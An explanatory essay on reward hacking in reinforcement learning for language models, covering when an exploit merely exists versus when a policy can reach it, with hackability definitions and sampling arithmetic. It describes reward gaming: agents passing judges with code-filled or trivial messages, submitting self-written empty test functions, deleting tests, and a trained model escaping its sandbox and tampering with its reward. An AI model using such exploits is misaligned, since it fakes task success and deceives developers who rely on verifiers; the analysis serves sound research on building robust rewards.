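# Reward exploits that exist and reward exploits a policy can reach

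## Rewards, policies and exploits

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt and making the better-scoring behaviour more common. For language models, the score, or reward, usually comes from a program: a test suite, a rule that compares answers, or a second language model acting as judge. A program can only measure something simpler than what its designer wants, so some behaviours earn the reward without doing the task. These behaviours are called exploits, and using them is called reward hacking. Some exploits exist in a training environment for an entire run without the model ever using them, while others start as rare accidents and become most of what the model does. The outcome depends partly on the environment and partly on the model.

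*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, presents a benchmark of 1,120 tasks set in a simulated smartphone, where an AI agent handles email, messages, a calendar and other apps. The verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, checks only what the agent changes or sends, not what it looks up. It compares each of those actions with a reference list written by human annotators. It compares details directly when they must match exactly, such as which email the agent answers, and uses a language model to judge whether the agent's text is equivalent to the reference text when the wording may vary.

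Some of the tasks only require search, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. The agent can look up as much as it likes, but only its final message to the user counts, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge's verdict on that message.

When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its messages. In their printed example, the agent had to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. Its message starts with a sensible sentence about counting events, followed by nested conditionals. The judge passed the message even though it contains no answer. The designers then added a check on the style of the message, the same for every task, and report that it stopped the hacking. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same software platform,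 says this happened in early experiments.

We can ask whether a reward exploit existed before training began, whether the model could have produced it at the start, and whether a weaker model would ever have found it. These questions can have different answers, and we need some vocabulary to distinguish them.

### A coding task with a hole in it

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, train small language models on programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. In one puzzle, the model must write a function that takes three whole numbers, writes them in binary, joins them in whichever order gives the largest number, and returns that number. For 1, 2 and 3 the right answer is 30. A short program can solve the puzzle by trying all six orders and returning the largest result.

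The prompt also states that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show that function, so a model can write its own. The scoring program gives half a point for code that compiles, and three more points if the code passes either a hidden test suite, typically dozens of cases, or the model's own run_tests(). A submission that always returns zero, with a run_tests() that checks nothing, gets full marks.

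The *environment* consists of the puzzle, the starter code and the scoring program. The *verifier* is the scoring program. The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over what it does on each task. Given the same prompt twice, it will usually write two different programs, and every possible program has some probability, usually a tiny one. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt. The *true reward* is what the designer wants, here a function that works for any three numbers in the permitted range. The *proxy reward* is what the verifier actually rewards.

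Closing the run_tests() hole would not make the proxy and the true reward identical. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a more realistic kind of coding environment, built from real bug reports in public software projects. The agent receives the old version of the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its repair. Passing them only approximates a correct fix. An agent can also delete or alter tests, write code that handles only the tested inputs, or exit early with a success signal. If the environment's builders forgot to remove the project's later history, the agent can copy the published repair.

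Judge models leave a gap of another sort. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets out the usual arrangement: the judge receives a question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and returns yes or no, which becomes a reward of one or zero. Trivial text with no solution in it can draw a yes, even from large commercial models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, states the general point: the policy optimises the reward somebody implemented, whatever the designer had in mind. (It also cites a formal definition, on which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward.)

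What counts as an exploit is less clear than the run_tests() example suggests. Deng and colleagues count a submission with a correct solution as a hack if its run_tests() would also have passed a useless placeholder. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, many of the apparent hacks in one training run were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the tests checked too little. These programs earned a reward without solving the task, though few people would call that cheating. Hacking rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define a hack in the same way.

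### Sample, score, reinforce

In the default set-up of Deng and colleagues, the model writes 16 programs for each of 16 puzzles at every training step, and the verifier scores all 256. The training algorithm compares each program's score with the average for its puzzle, then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average programs somewhat more probable and below-average ones somewhat less probable. The adjusted model writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats, usually for hundreds of steps.

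This is *on-policy* reinforcement learning: the model trains on its own attempts (or, in large runs, those of a version a few updates old) rather than on examples written by others. Commercial runs use the same loop at a larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives 1,568 prompts per step with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per update.

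Suppose that of 16 programs for the binary puzzle, three are correct, twelve fail, and one cheats by returning zero and defining its own empty run_tests(). The cheat gets the same top score as the three correct programs, so the update makes all four more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* states the general rule that training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

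If none of the 16 programs contains a run_tests(), the exploit still exists and would still earn full marks. But it doesn't affect the update, because the algorithm only compares attempts that the policy made. A behaviour that the policy never samples is never directly reinforced. Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning for many kinds of task, lists this among the conditions for hacking in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The model must start with a nonzero probability of producing the hack, which training can then amplify.

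The word "directly" matters in that rule because a model's behaviours share the same weights, so an update to one changes others. In one experiment, Prime Intellect gave a small model a hidden reward for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. Unrewarded words also became more common. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, apparently because the model had switched to a type of story in which a weekday could be mentioned. Deng and colleagues include similar spillover in their simulation of training, where hacking on one puzzle can raise the tendency to hack on others. A behaviour too rare to appear at the first step may therefore appear at the fiftieth, because training has meanwhile reinforced a related behaviour.

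The Gaia2 agent may have taken this route. Perhaps a message with a little stray code got past the judge, messages like it became more common, and some of those contained more code. This is a guess, because Froger and colleagues do not trace the sequence, but it fits their remark that the code became increasingly complex.

### Existing and reachable exploits

An *existing exploit* is one that some possible behaviour would carry out, whether or not any policy produces that behaviour. A *reachable exploit* is one that a policy is likely enough to carry out that we should expect to see it at least once in a stated number of rollouts. Whether an exploit is reachable therefore depends on the policy and the number of rollouts as well as the environment, which alone determines whether the exploit exists. For example, an exploit that occurs in one out of 10,000 rollouts is unreachable in a trial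 of 100 rollouts but reachable in a run that samples 25,000 at every step.

In these terms, the Gaia2 exploit existed before training. Nothing in the account suggests that the judge changed during the run, so a message that fooled it late in the run would also have fooled it at the start. It is unknown whether the policy could have produced that message at the start, because the account includes neither a starting rate nor the model's name. The elaborate version was quite possibly out of reach at first, but some cruder version that the judge also passed must have come within reach at some point, or there would have been nothing to reinforce.

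Answering the question about a weaker model would require a second training run, and the paper reports none. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives better evidence that an exploit can exist, and even be easy, without a given policy reaching it often enough to matter. It tested language models that judge answers to mathematics problems. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%. Although these exploits are easy to produce, when Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from the small model they meant to train, only 19 fell into any of the 14 families of exploits they were tracking.

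They then trained that model against the same judge for 300 steps. Responses from the 14 families appeared 5 times in 76,800 attempts, and no exploit spread. So sampling an exploit a handful of times is not enough for it to spread, although it can't spread unless the policy can reach it.

In further runs, Lyu and colleagues kept the same judges and changed the policy. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on examples that included the tricks, so that it would occasionally produce each one. Exploits took over in 12 of the 21 runs that started this way on hard problems. They took over in none of the three comparison runs, which used hard problems and the most easily fooled judge but left out the planted examples. The exploits had existed all along, and the fine-tuning changed how often the policy sampled them. The runs are strong evidence that the policy matters, but we can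 infer little from them about how often this happens without planting, because about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were planted.

EleutherAI, a research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and put hints to the exploits in the problem descriptions. It expected reinforcement learning to bring out the hacking, but mid-sized models from the Qwen 3 family hardly hacked unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. This was partly because the models were too weak. In a follow-up experiment, the smallest Qwen model failed to find many of the exploit types.

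Whether a model finds an exploit depends on its inclination as well as its skill. In that follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on one set of exploits and tested them on exploits of other types. When the prompt asked for hacks, a large Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without the request, the GPT-OSS model still exploited about 25%, and the Qwen model fewer than 5%. The unprompted rate is the one that matters in an ordinary training run, where the prompt doesn't ask for exploits.

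### Judging whether an environment is fit for training

Choosing the wrong environments for a run can waste days of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and, in that time, flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

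The behavior a model may learn from reward exploits is a bigger concern than lost compute. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments with known exploits. In simulated tests afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic chose environments that a model had hacked during at least one real run or that reviewers had inspected and found hackable. Inspection establishes that an exploit exists, but only a hack during a run demonstrates that some policy reached it.

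A reviewer who treats every existing exploit as disqualifying will reject environments that would have trained a given model well, and will spend scarce repair time on tricks that this model almost never tries, like the lone brace. But judging only by what the current model has been seen to do risks missing exploits it could find later. Before training, *MiMo-V2.6* used a separate agent to attack its coding environments, and the agent found many exploits that had never appeared in its training runs and that its clean-up procedures did not cover. *MiMo-V2.6* closed these exploits but still audited the run during training, because the changing policy might discover shortcuts the attacker had missed.

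A verifier can be accurate on a fixed set of answers and still be exploited by a policy trained against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based and language-model verifiers for mathematics, and finds that the language models are more accurate on a fixed set but more open to hacking once a policy trains against them. A fixed set contains answers an earlier model gave, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. The Gaia2 verifier agrees with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, but those attempts came from various models working through the benchmark. Froger and colleagues also tested it on deliberately altered reference solutions. They say this test can only catch behaviour somebody anticipated, which did not include messages full of conditionals.

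## When an exploit exists: definitions over a set of policies

An exploit exists if some possible behaviour would carry it out. "Possible" could cover any text a computer can print, or only text that a particular model might write. The simplest definitions leave out the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring whenever the proxy reward is far above the true reward for some action in some situation. A judge that accepts a lone opening brace as a correct answer meets this definition even if no model ever writes the brace.

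Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare whole policies instead. They call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that the reward functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here J₁(π) and J₂(π) are policy π's average reward under the first and second reward functions. If the set contains no such pair, the two reward functions are *unhackable*.

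In Deng and colleagues' LeetCode environment, code earns half a point for compiling and three more for passing either the hidden tests or tests the policy wrote itself. Suppose one policy never cheats, always writes code that compiles, and solves 30% of the puzzles, for an average of 1.4 points. Another policy solves nothing but writes an empty `run_tests()` every time, and averages 3.5 points. The proxy reward ranks the cheating policy above the honest one and the true reward reverses that order, so the two rewards are hackable relative to any set that contains both policies.

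This definition doesn't refer to training. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, and they ask only whether moving to such a policy could lower the true reward. They assume nothing about how the search proceeds because reinforcement learning is unpredictable. It often stops short of the best policy, and sometimes switches to quite different behaviour late in a run.

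### The cleaning robot

The running example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1), one point for each clean room. The proxy reward is (1, 0, 0), which gives one point for a clean attic and none for the other rooms.

Suppose at first that the robot has only four policies.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
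|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 |

The proxy misses a lot here, but the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair because whenever one policy scores higher than another on the proxy, it also scores higher on the true reward.

Suppose a fifth policy, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, becomes available. Its true reward is 2 and its proxy reward is 0. Cleaning only the attic has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, so the two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders. Adding the fifth policy therefore makes the pair of reward functions hackable, even though the house and both functions are unchanged.

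The proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable on the larger set. Skalse and colleagues let the robot clean any combination of rooms, which makes eight policies, and show that the proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable on all of them. Omitting the kitchen can't reverse a ranking, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room that the proxy counts. Rounding can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is worth more.

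An unhackable proxy can still have exploits. With the original four policies, the robot can clean only the attic and get the full proxy reward. Most people would call that an exploit. The definition permits it because it rules out only reversals, and the proxy ranks cleaning one room and cleaning three equally. Raising an unhackable proxy's reward never lowers the true reward, but the robot may still leave the job unfinished.

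### Why a set with any volume is hackable

So far the robot has always followed a fixed plan. Now it can also choose at random among the original four, with any probabilities. If it cleans all three rooms half the time and nothing the other half, its true reward averages 1.5 and its proxy reward averages 0.5. Always cleaning the attic earns 1 on both. The two rewards now rank these policies in opposite orders, even though the robot has learned no new cleaning routine.

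The reversal can also happen between two nearly identical policies. A robot that picks each of the four routines 25% of the time has an average true reward of 1.5 and an average proxy reward of 0.75. If it instead picks the attic routine 24.8% of the time and "nothing" and "all three" 25.1% of the time each, the average true reward rises to 1.501 and the average proxy reward falls to 0.749.

This happens in general because expected reward is linear in what Skalse and colleagues call *visit counts*. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the number of times it can expect to take action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is then

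$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The reward function determines the reward for each action, and the policy determines how often each action is taken. The policy's expected return is reward times frequency, summed over all actions. The robot makes a single choice, so its frequencies are the probabilities of the four routines.

We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. For each reward function, reward rises fastest in one direction, and points that earn equal reward lie on a flat sheet at right angles to that direction. If the sheets of two reward functions cross at an angle through the same point, they have a wedge between them where one reward is higher than at the point and the other is lower. Any policy in the wedge forms a reversed pair with the policy at the point.

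To avoid every reversal, then, the set of policies must have nothing in the wedge. That is impossible if the set contains an *open set*, meaning a policy together with all sufficiently similar policies in every direction, because the wedge begins right at the point. (The proof also has to show that a small region of action probabilities becomes a full region of visit counts, with no dimension squashed flat. It does, as long as every policy in the region gives every action some chance.)

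Two rewards can be unhackable only if their sheets coincide or one of them has no sheets. If the sheets coincide, the rewards either rise in the same direction and rank policies identically, or rise in opposite directions and rank them in reverse. Because the sheets are flat, a relationship that holds near one point holds everywhere. A reward with no sheets gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards with identical rankings *equivalent* and a reward with a constant score *trivial*. Their Theorem 1 is that on any set of policies containing an open set, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent. Corollary 1 applies this to the set of all policies whose choices depend only on the current situation. On that set, a useful proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable.

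Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains under two restrictions meant to exclude policies that training would never settle on. One keeps only the policies that come close to the maximum reward, and the other keeps only those that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. Both sets still contain open sets, which is enough for the problem to arise.

### Why finite sets escape, and how little that gives

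A finite set of policies is a set of separate points, so the wedge between two rewards' level sets can contain none of them. One reward's level sets can therefore tilt slightly relative to the other's without passing through any policy.

Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that a finite set of policies always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its exact opposite. Every ranking has to flip along the way, and two policies must tie before their ranking flips. At the first tie, the changed reward has lost at least one distinction that the true reward makes but hasn't reversed any.

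*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this argument. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line, the first tie is between all of them, so the proxy at that point is trivial. Any set of two policies has this problem, since two points always lie on a line. The corrected theorem excludes such sets, but its main message is unchanged.

The theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, which may differ from the true reward by only a single tie, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular verifier is unhackable. For example, the robot's eight fixed plans are a finite set, yet the attic-only proxy is hackable on them.

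### Why "probability above zero" is no useful line

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. For a language model, a seemingly natural way to limit the set is to count only behaviour that the model could produce, meaning behaviour to which it gives a probability above zero.

This excludes almost nothing, because a language model gives every text up to the length limit some chance of being written. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the function that turns its scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero, so every token is possible at every position. Such a model belongs to the kind of set that Corollary 1 relies on, in which every policy gives every action positive probability.

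The line also groups together cases that are very different in practice, because it treats all probabilities above zero alike. An exploit that takes 50 particular tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand given the tokens before it, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰. At 25,000 attempts per update, roughly the scale of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, we would expect to wait about 4 × 10¹⁴⁵ updates to see it once. The small model that Lyu and colleagues tested produced one of their tracked exploits in about one out of 9,200 responses, and a policy that already hacks often might produce one in half of its responses.

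The one exception is truncated sampling. Many systems keep only the most probable tokens at each position, which gives every other token a probability of exactly zero. An exploit that requires one of those discarded tokens is impossible for that policy under those settings. But the cut-off applies to the model's current probabilities, and training changes those. An update that rewards some related behaviour can lift a token above the cut-off, so an exploit that was impossible at the first step may become possible later in the run.

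We could also count only policies close to the starting one. If the starting policy gives every action some chance, any neighbourhood around it, however small, contains an open set, so Theorem 1 applies again. The robot that moved from 25% to 25.1% shows this. It also shows why proximity might still be useful, because the reversal was real but amounted to only a thousandth of a clean room. A yes-or-no definition treats that reversal the same as the one between the honest coder and the cheat. A useful restriction has to specify how probable a behaviour must be before we count it and how large a reversal must be before we care.

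### What the original definition leaves for later

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, mainly because it treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and true rewards alike. A complex behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward makes the pair of rewards hackable, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their example is an agent that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and the existence of that behaviour is no reason to fear the dishwashing reward.

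They do worry about *simple* behaviours of this kind. An agent may learn one early in training, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then lose it as optimisation continues. Whether the robot's fifth policy does harm depends on where training starts. If the robot starts out cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, training on the attic proxy may leave it cleaning only the attic, and the owner ends up with one fewer clean room. If it starts out doing nothing, the same training can only improve the house.

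They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking", and suggest that later work estimate how likely optimisation is to meet a given sequence of policies and measure hackability in proportion to that probability. They also suggest an approximate version, which ignores a reversal unless the true rewards of the two policies differ by more than ε, and a probabilistic version, based on how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. All three replace a yes-or-no answer with a quantity.

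### Measuring against a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind. For example, average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic flow as long as people drive roughly as they normally do. They therefore fix a *base policy* to represent ordinary behaviour and state their definitions relative to it.

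A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. This rules out rewards unrelated to the goal. Hacking *occurs* when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if some policy that is optimal for it would get less true reward than the base policy.

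We can apply this to the robot with its five routines. Suppose the base policy cleans the bedroom and kitchen 80% of the time, all three rooms 10% of the time, and nothing otherwise. Its average true reward is 1.9, and the attic proxy has a correlation of about 0.5 with the true reward. A robot that learns to clean only the attic gets a true reward of 1, so hacking has occurred. Now suppose the base policy does nothing 90% of the time and cleans the whole house 10% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.3, and every policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a higher true reward than that, so the same proxy on the same policy set is not hackable from this starting point.

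Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, in a small gridworld, and on a language model trained with a learned reward. In all five, the proxy and true rewards correlated under the base policy, and unrestricted training on the proxy pushed the true reward below the base policy's. In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars learned to block the highway on-ramps. Cars on the highway sped up, which raised the average speed, while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, which is the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

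They criticise the earlier definition as too restrictive, saying that a proxy is unhackable only if it matches the true reward up to scaling. That is true for the set of all policies but not for finite sets, as the robot's (1, 1, 0) proxy shows. Their stronger point is that a definition should include a threshold for how bad a policy has to be, which most earlier work lacked.

Their threshold also has a drawback. Suppose a coding model solves 10% of its puzzles before training, and afterwards solves 30% and cheats on the rest. Its true reward has tripled, so by this definition no hacking has occurred. A designer worried about the habits the model is learning would still call the cheating hacking.

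The correlation test can also pass a verifier with a large hole, since a behaviour that the base policy almost never shows has almost no effect on the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues intend this. They want to allow proxies that are badly wrong about behaviour the base policy rarely shows, and they use the definition to justify penalising policies for moving too far from the base. Their theorem also shows why a nonzero probability isn't enough. It applies only if the base policy gives some probability to everything the new policy does, and even then its guarantee shrinks as the new policy concentrates on things the base policy rarely does. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 and the new policy always gives the same answer. If the base policy gave that answer once in a hundred attempts, the proxy reward must rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any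 improvement in true reward. If the base policy gave it once in a million attempts, the proxy reward must rise by more than 436 standard deviations.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same idea but trains the policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true reward, so that the policy can't exploit the quirks of a single proxy.

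The verdict depends on the reference point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to theory that measures a policy against the best possible one, because a policy worse than the best can still do people good. They draw the line between beneficial and harmful at the value people would get with no agent. By that standard, a robot that cleans only the attic does no harm, whatever it cleaned before, because a house with no robot has no clean rooms. This suits their question of how bad deployment could get, but it's less useful for finding out whether a reward has taught a model to cheat.

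### A set of two policies

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the smallest useful policy set. Their method trains a policy on a human-written proxy reward, collects preferences between that policy's behavior and a reference policy's, learns a correction to the reward from those preferences, and repeats.

They prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. The repaired reward and the true reward are therefore unhackable relative to the set containing just those two policies. The proof needs strong assumptions: the preferences contain no noise and cover every pair of attempts the two policies could produce, the repaired reward agrees with every preference, and training finds the best policy for that reward.

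The two definitions nearly coincide when the set contains only two policies. There is then one pair to compare, and a policy that is optimal for the repaired reward can't lose that comparison under the repaired reward, so the only question is whether it loses under the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues ask the same question, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues derive unhackability in both senses from the same theorem.

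The result doesn't cover any third policy, and further training can produce one. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards for longer than during the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiments used noisy simulated preferences and didn't meet its assumptions. As in the robot example, but in a more realistic setting, the reward was good enough for the policies already compared but not for a later one.

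### Allowing small reversals

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the idea of reversed rankings to a different kind of proxy, the *world model*. This is a learned simulator that predicts what will follow each action, and some agents train inside one. Here the reward is correct but the predictions are not. The paper calls two world models exploitable if some policy scores higher than another under one model and lower under the other.

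Expected reward isn't linear in a model's predictions, so the original proof doesn't apply. The paper's proof instead uses the direction in which each model's expected reward rises fastest as the policy changes. Unless the two directions agree everywhere, some small change to the policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. As before, two non-trivial models are either equivalent or exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

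Here, restricting the policies to a finite set no longer guarantees that an interesting unexploitable pair exists. The paper gives a task with three policies for which there is no such pair. This is less alarming than it sounds, because every possible world model in that task ranks the three policies in the same order.

More useful for our purposes is the relaxed definition. Two models are *ε-exploitable* only if some pair of policies is reversed by more than ε under both. Small disagreements no longer count, and a positive guarantee becomes possible. Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any single step, and let h be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as

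$$h < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

(The paper also gives an exact bound, which is slightly looser.) With δ at 0.001, the bound on reversals is about 0.1 out of a possible 10 when planning 10 steps ahead, and about 10 out of a possible 100 when planning 100 steps ahead. For the same small error, the bound is 100 times as large in absolute terms and 10 times as large relative to the possible total.

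A similar argument works for a verifier that marks each attempt right or wrong. Suppose every policy in the set gives a probability of at most q to the behaviours that the verifier misjudges. Then each policy's average proxy reward is within q of its average true reward. If the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gaps between the policies can't both be larger than q. If q is one in 10,000, the smaller gap is at most a hundredth of a percentage point, even though the exploits exist and the pair of rewards is hackable in the strict sense. If the set includes a policy that cheats every time, q is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out any reversal.

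The number that matters is q, and it has to hold for every policy the run might pass through. Measuring it on the starting policy isn't enough, because q tends to rise each time training samples a misjudged behaviour and rewards it.

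## How likely a policy is to come upon an exploit

Suppose that one rollout contains a particular exploit with probability p. The rollout misses the exploit with probability 1 − p, and N independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Take a run with 1,024 rollouts per step and 1,000 steps, or 1,024,000 rollouts in all, and hold p fixed throughout.

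| p | Average wait for the first hit | Average number of hits in the run | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 steps | 102 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 98 steps | 10 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 977 steps | 1 | 64% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9,800 steps | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 977,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.1% |

An exploit with p = 10⁻⁶ counts as reachable here because the run contains one hit on average, but 36% of such runs would never sample it. Two runs with the same model and settings can therefore differ by chance in whether they sample the exploit. Larger runs bring rarer exploits within reach. At 25,000 rollouts per step, about the scale of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, 1,000 steps would contain about 25 hits of the same exploit.

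If the exploit is more likely on some tasks than on others, the average p over the tasks still determines the chance of a first hit, as long as p is small. An exploit that occurs in 1% of attempts at one task in 10,000, and never elsewhere, also has an average p of 10⁻⁶.

The experiment with mathematics judges is consistent with the arithmetic. Lyu and colleagues measured a starting rate of about one tracked exploit in 9,200 responses. At that rate, their run without planted examples should have contained about eight tracked exploits. It contained five, which is well within the range of chance.

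Training can reinforce a sampled exploit only if it also earns a reward. If the verifier accepts the exploit only some of the time, the chance that a rollout contains a rewarded exploit is p times the acceptance rate, so an exploit accepted one time in a hundred is rewarded a hundredth as often as it is sampled. Lyu and colleagues multiply this chance by the number of rollouts per step to get *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

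Prime Intellect concludes from its hidden-word experiments that no rarity threshold is safe, and that rare hacks take longer to learn but can still be learned. Its rarest word was "Tuesday", which appeared in 0.16% of stories before training. With 128 stories per step, it would appear about once every five steps, which isn't rare by the standards of the table. A word with p = 10⁻⁶ would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in the 100 steps of that run. The experiments are good evidence about exploits that occur once in several hundred rollouts, but not about exploits a thousand times rarer.

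### Temperature and truncated sampling

The sampling settings can change p while the model stays the same. At each position, a language model gives every possible next token v a score z_v. The sampler divides the scores by a number τ, called the *temperature*, and turns them into probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

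A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens even more, until the sampler always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures even out the probabilities.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) describes a temperature of 1.0 as the default in most reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, and compares it with 0.6 and 1.2. Suppose an exploit begins with three unusual tokens, and at each position the model gives the unusual token a probability of one in a thousand and a single ordinary token the rest. The probability of all three together is 10⁻⁹ at temperature 1.0, about 10⁻¹⁵ at 0.6, and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at 1.2. In the run above, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 would increase the chance of ever seeing this opening from 0.1% to about 3%.

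A higher temperature helps less with a long exploit, because it also adds mistakes. If the three unusual tokens must be followed by 200 ordinary ones, each with a probability of 99% at temperature 1, the policy gets all 200 right 13% of the time at temperature 1 but only 1.4% of the time at 1.2 (again with one alternative at each position). The three unusual tokens become about 30 times as likely and the 200 ordinary ones about a tenth as likely, so the whole exploit is only about three times as likely as at temperature 1.

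Truncated sampling rules out the unlikely tokens at each position. Two common forms are *top-k* sampling, which keeps the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) includes both as options for generating training rollouts with one of its models. In the example above, the ordinary token already has 99.9% of the probability, so top-p sampling at 95% removes the unusual token and the exploit can't occur in any number of rollouts. An exploit made entirely of tokens that are kept becomes slightly more likely, because the probability of the removed tokens is redistributed among the remaining ones.

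An exploit's base rate applies only to the sampling settings used to measure it. An exploit can look unreachable in a test at temperature 0.6 even though the training run, at temperature 1, will sample it within a few steps.

Some researchers deliberately make rare behaviour more common. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) tested different temperatures early and late in a long run and found that more diverse rollouts worked better, and that high temperatures late in the run helped the model keep improving. *EEPO* (2025) compares its method with raising the temperature, increasing the number of rollouts and changing the update so that it favours unlikely tokens more. These measures are meant to find rare correct solutions, but they don't distinguish those solutions from rare exploits.

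### Why a paying exploit can go unfound

Some reinforcement-learning theorems guarantee that an algorithm will eventually find the best policy for its reward. If they applied to real training runs, the policy would eventually adopt every exploit that earned more reward than doing the task as intended, and p would affect only how long that took.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives an early explanation of why proofs that some algorithms learn the reward-maximizing policy don't apply to real agents. One such algorithm, value iteration, estimates how good every situation is and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. Turner imagines a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration would eventually send the agent to take it. But a real agent doesn't try every action, and one that did would soon destroy itself. If an agent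 never tries the drug, training never reinforces taking it.

The essay is mainly about whether trained agents come to value reward for its own sake. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the usual algorithms for language models. Turner also accepts that an agent that happened to press its own reward button while exploring would become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of its reach early on. So the argument does not rule out a policy learning an exploit that it samples. Turner had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, which may have been trained on a lot of text about test programs and how to fool them.

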